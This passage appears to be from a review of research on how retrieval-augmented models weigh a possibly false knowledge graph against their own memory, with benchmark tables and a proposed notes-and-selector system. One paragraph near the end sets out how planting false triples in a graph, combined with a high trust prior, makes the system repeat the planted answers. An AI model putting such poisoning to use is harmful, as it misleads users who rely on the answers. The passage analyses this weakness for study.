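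The table gives the scores of thirteen existing methods on right and wrong graphs. The last four ran only on Llama, because they need access to a model's internal probabilities or special training.

| Method | How it works | Qwen, right | Qwen, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | Must use the graph alone | 71.1 | −66.7 | 53.3 | −18.5 |
| Plain reader | May use graph and memory | 70.5 | −63.9 | 55.7 | −19.1 |
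| FaithfulRAG | Finds conflicts, then follows the context | 71.4 | −74.1 | 60.9 | −66.4 |
| TruthfulRAG | Keeps paths that unsettle the model | 68.0 | −70.7 | 58.1 | −58.1 |
| Self-Route | Uses memory only if the context is silent | 67.4 | −60.7 | 64.3 | −57.8 |
| InstructRAG | Explains its reading, then answers | 64.0 | −58.7 | 60.7 | −46.4 |
| USC | Picks the most consistent of several answers | 71.6 | −56.9 | 61.8 | −35.6 |
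| Astute RAG | Writes down its memory, then compares | 40.1 | −8.4 | 21.5 | −8.9 |
| GenRead | Never reads the graph | 1.2 | −1.5 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| CK-PLUG | Weights the context by entropy | – | – | 53.3 | −41.3 |
| TCR | Trained to balance the two | – | – | 56.7 | −41.5 |
| CAD | Amplifies the context by a fixed amount | – | – | 60.3 | −45.5 |
| AdaCAD | Amplifies it by the divergence | – | – | 66.8 | −61.5 |

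No method did well on both correct and wrong graphs. With Qwen, the seven methods that relied mainly on the context all scored between −57 and −74 on wrong graphs. Astute RAG and GenRead avoided those losses but missed much of the benefit of correct graphs. The plain Llama reader lost less than most on wrong graphs because it often abstained.

### AdaCAD when the model knows better

With Llama, AdaCAD scored best on correct graphs and second-worst on wrong ones. To see why, Pham Van and Tran gave Llama the wrong graph for the 267 questions it had answered correctly from memory. The table shows the results in percent.

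| Outcome | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 19.9 | 47.9 | 69.7 |
| Abstained | 68.2 | 40.8 | 17.6 |
| Right answer | 12.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

Amplifying the context turned abstentions into wrong answers and recovered almost none of the answers the model knew. On wrong graphs, AdaCAD's α at the first word of the answer averaged 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it didn't. For the same question, α was slightly higher with the wrong graph than with the right one. The divergence is therefore a weak sign that the graph is wrong, and AdaCAD responds to it by relying more on the context.

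These measurements are good evidence that AdaCAD misfires on false contexts, but they don't fully settle whether the divergence carries information about which source is right. The graph is wrong in every case, and only what the model knows varies. The odds formula requires comparing conflicts in which only the graph is right with conflicts in which only the model is right. AdaCAD's score also fell as α rose, from −38 in the third of cases with the lowest α to −79 in the third with the highest, but this trend disappeared when Pham Van and Tran averaged α over every word of the answer.

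Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the divergence. *CoCoA* (2025) argues that the divergence doesn't separate meaningful changes from noise. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four signals for deciding which source to trust, and found that a large divergence was a poorer guide than whether the context made the model more certain of its top choice.

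Their own method leans towards the context when the context makes the model more certain, and towards memory when it doesn't. When Llama3-8B knew the answer but was given a false passage, the method raised exact answers from 4.5% to 33.3%. Three other models rose from 1 to 5% to between 16 and 23%, but lost 2 to 4 points on questions where the passage was right and their memory wrong. The method chooses a direction case by case, so Pham Van and Tran overgeneralize when they describe earlier methods as fixed in advance. But it still fails on most false passages, and a persuasive forgery could also make a model more certain, which would push the method towards the false context.

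### Notes, two answers and a selector

The system that Pham Van and Tran propose tries to supply both halves of the odds formula, a prior on the context and separate evidence about the model's memory. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the question and the graph's facts, and writes up to eight notes on what it knows. A note can confirm a fact, contradict it, add a related one or fill a gap. The system runs this step six times and counts how often each note appears.
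2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful. The system turns the estimate into wording such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model reads the question again with the unedited graph and the notes. It reports separately what the graph says and what it knows, states whether the two conflict, and draws a conclusion.
4. A selector, which is another small trained program, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts the graph's answer for the prior, and applies the 50% rule.

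The notes matter because reading a false graph seems to suppress what a model knows. When given wrong graphs, the plain Qwen reader correctly answered 8.2% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 67.0% when the notes were in its prompt. For Llama, the figure rose from 12.0% to 32.2%.

The confidence in step 2 is the estimated probability adjusted for relevance. The system doubles the odds for a note that bears on the answer and divides them by four for a side fact. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the system presents the first as 67% likely and the second as 20%. This gives useful knowledge more weight but somewhat overstates how likely it is to be true.

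Pham Van and Tran trained the selector with a prior of 0.25. When an operator states a different prior π, the selector multiplies the odds of any answer that comes from the graph by

[π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75]

Suppose the graph's answer has a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. With a prior of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability rises to 67%. The system would abstain at the first setting and give the answer at the second. An answer from memory keeps the same probability, although it should become less likely as the context becomes more trustworthy. Pham Van and Tran accept this flaw because they would rather not suppress what the model knows.

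### The scores, graph by graph

With the prior at 0.25, the system scored 45.3 overall with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama. The best existing methods scored 29.4 (USC with Qwen) and 27.5 (the plain reader with Llama).

| Model and method | Right | Incomplete | Wrong | Contradictory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain reader | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| Qwen, USC | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
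| Qwen, proposed system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama, plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama, USC | 61.8 | 30.7 | −35.6 | 49.2 | 26.5 |
| Llama, proposed system | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 | 35.0 |

With Qwen, the system's whole lead over USC comes from the wrong graphs, where it is 75 points ahead. It is slightly behind in the other three conditions. Wrong graphs make up a quarter of the test, so a collection with fewer false facts would show a smaller gain.

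Pham Van and Tran developed the system on these questions, which probably inflates its scores. The planted answer was "George Washington" in 15% of the wrong graphs, a cue the trained parts could have learned. But leaving out those cases and the matching contradictory ones barely changes the overall scores (46.1 and 35.4). With Qwen, the system takes about a dozen model calls and 5.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.07 seconds for the plain reader.

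On contradictory graphs, the system does no better than USC, which generates several answers and has the model choose the most consistent. The system scores 55.0 to USC's 57.2 with Qwen, and 48.9 to 49.2 with Llama. This case is the closest to an agent that has found both the guidebook and the newspaper. The prior describes how far to trust the context as a whole, so it can't favour 1962 over 1971 when the context contains both. The notes can help decide between them only if the model already knows the year.

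The system handles contradictory graphs better than the plain reader, by 8.5 points with Qwen and 7.1 with Llama. Its longer answer, which keeps the two sources apart, also contained the right name in 89.3% of cases with Qwen, up from 75.7%. But it mentioned a conflict between the graph and the model's knowledge in only 38.8% of them, so users would often not learn that the graph supported a different answer.

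### How much of the gain comes from the prior

Pham Van and Tran also mixed right and wrong graphs in different proportions and set the prior to match each mix. The system then beat the best existing method by up to 26 points. The table gives approximate scores for Qwen. The last column shows the scores if the operator leaves the prior at 0.25, calculated from the system's scores on right and wrong graphs at that setting.

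| Share of right graphs | Best existing method | System, prior set to the share | System, prior left at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 24 | 23 |
| 25% | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 16 | 37 | 41 |
| 75% | 39 | 51 | 53 |
| 90% | 59 | 62 | 60 |
| 99% | 70 | 72 | 64 |

With its prior left unchanged, the system follows a fixed rule, and it still beats every existing method until about 91% of the graphs are correct. Setting the prior correctly adds 8 points when nearly all the graphs are correct, but it helps little at lower shares and may do slight harm in the middle of the range. The pattern is the same with Llama. One possible reason is that a stated prior of 0.25 counts all four kinds of graph. Incomplete graphs give no answer, and half of the graphs that give a single answer are correct, so the stated 0.25 may effectively be closer to 0.5.

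The notes contribute much more. Without them, Qwen's overall score falls from 45.3 to 23.6 and Llama's from 35.0 to 20.6, neither meaningfully better than the plain reader. Wording every note as confident lowers the score by 7.1 points with Qwen and 9.3 with Llama. In these results, a fixed rule with good evidence about the model's memory achieves most of the improvement, although the paper's title puts the prior first.

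### When the model doesn't know

Notes can help only if the model knows something true to write down. Pham Van and Tran tested this with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, and Qwen got 60.5% of them wrong from memory. The system scored 2.0, while the plain reader scored 11.4. Raising the prior to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8, mostly by making the system behave like the plain reader.

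Outdated memory causes a similar loss. On GRACE questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns a company, the system with Qwen scored 16.1 points lower than the plain reader when the graph was right. The model had learned an earlier answer and sometimes used it instead of the graph's. Running the model repeatedly does not protect against such errors. In one case all six runs named the same wrong person as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, so the note looked as reliable as a true one.

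For statutes or a company's own documents, it may be better not to use the model's memory as a second source. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer only when the supplied documents support an answer, whatever the model remembers. Each training question came in three versions: with supporting documents, with both supporting and conflicting documents, and with the supporting documents removed. Qwen3-8B trained only to answer got 66.13% of the supported questions right, but it also answered every unsupported question. After the new training, it was right just as often on supported questions and abstained on every unsupported one.

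This rule would make a model abstain on GRACE's incomplete graphs even when its memory contains the fact that Melbourne is in Victoria. Abstaining wastes that knowledge in a quiz, but a tenant asking about a statute probably wants the model to abstain.

### Who sets the prior

Pham Van and Tran suggest a prior of 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones. An operator could instead estimate the prior by checking a sample of answers against the truth. If 80 of 100 are right, the true share of right answers is probably between 72% and 88%. A rough figure is often enough, since the system's overall score on GRACE changed by only about 2 points as the prior moved between 0.1 and 0.5.

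*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes a more direct control, which shifts a model's internal activity towards memory or the context, although someone still has to choose the setting. On one set of conflicts, the control raised the share of answers based on memory from 15.9% to 86.5%.

A correct prior is also less useful if the selector's probabilities are inaccurate. Pham Van and Tran recorded their hypotheses before testing the system on ClashEval, a set of web documents in which 89% of the cases contain an altered fact, such as a date or a drug dose. With Llama, the selector gave its candidate answers an average probability of 49% when only 18% were right, and setting the prior to the true share barely helped. The system scored −29.1, still better than the plain reader's −40.2, but GenRead scored −9.5 by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of questions. With Qwen,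 the system scored −22.5 and roughly tied with Astute RAG.

Raising the threshold for answering didn't make the system safe either. With errors limited to 5% of its answers, the system with Qwen could answer 93% of the questions when every document was intact, but only 16% when a tenth of the documents had an altered fact.

A single prior also hides differences between topics. Suppose half the questions put to a graph are about addresses, which it gets right 95% of the time, and half are about opening dates, which it gets right 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 57.5%, so with no other evidence the system should follow the graph on every question. It would then score +90 on addresses and −60 on dates, for an average of 15. With a separate prior for each topic, it would abstain on dates and average 45.

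An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Planting 100 false triples in a graph of a million barely changes its overall accuracy, but the graph is now nearly always wrong on questions about those 100 facts. If the operator has set the prior to 0.95, the selector multiplies the odds of each planted answer by 57. This raises a 5% probability to 75%, and the system repeats the false answer. The notes might catch a false claim about Melbourne, but not one about an obscure supplier. Pham Van and Tran don't present the system as a defence against targeted attacks.

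An operator could reasonably set a lower prior for triples that anyone can edit than for triples from an official register, and a third prior for a user's own claims. The published selector uses one prior for the whole context, so it would first need to track which source each answer came from.
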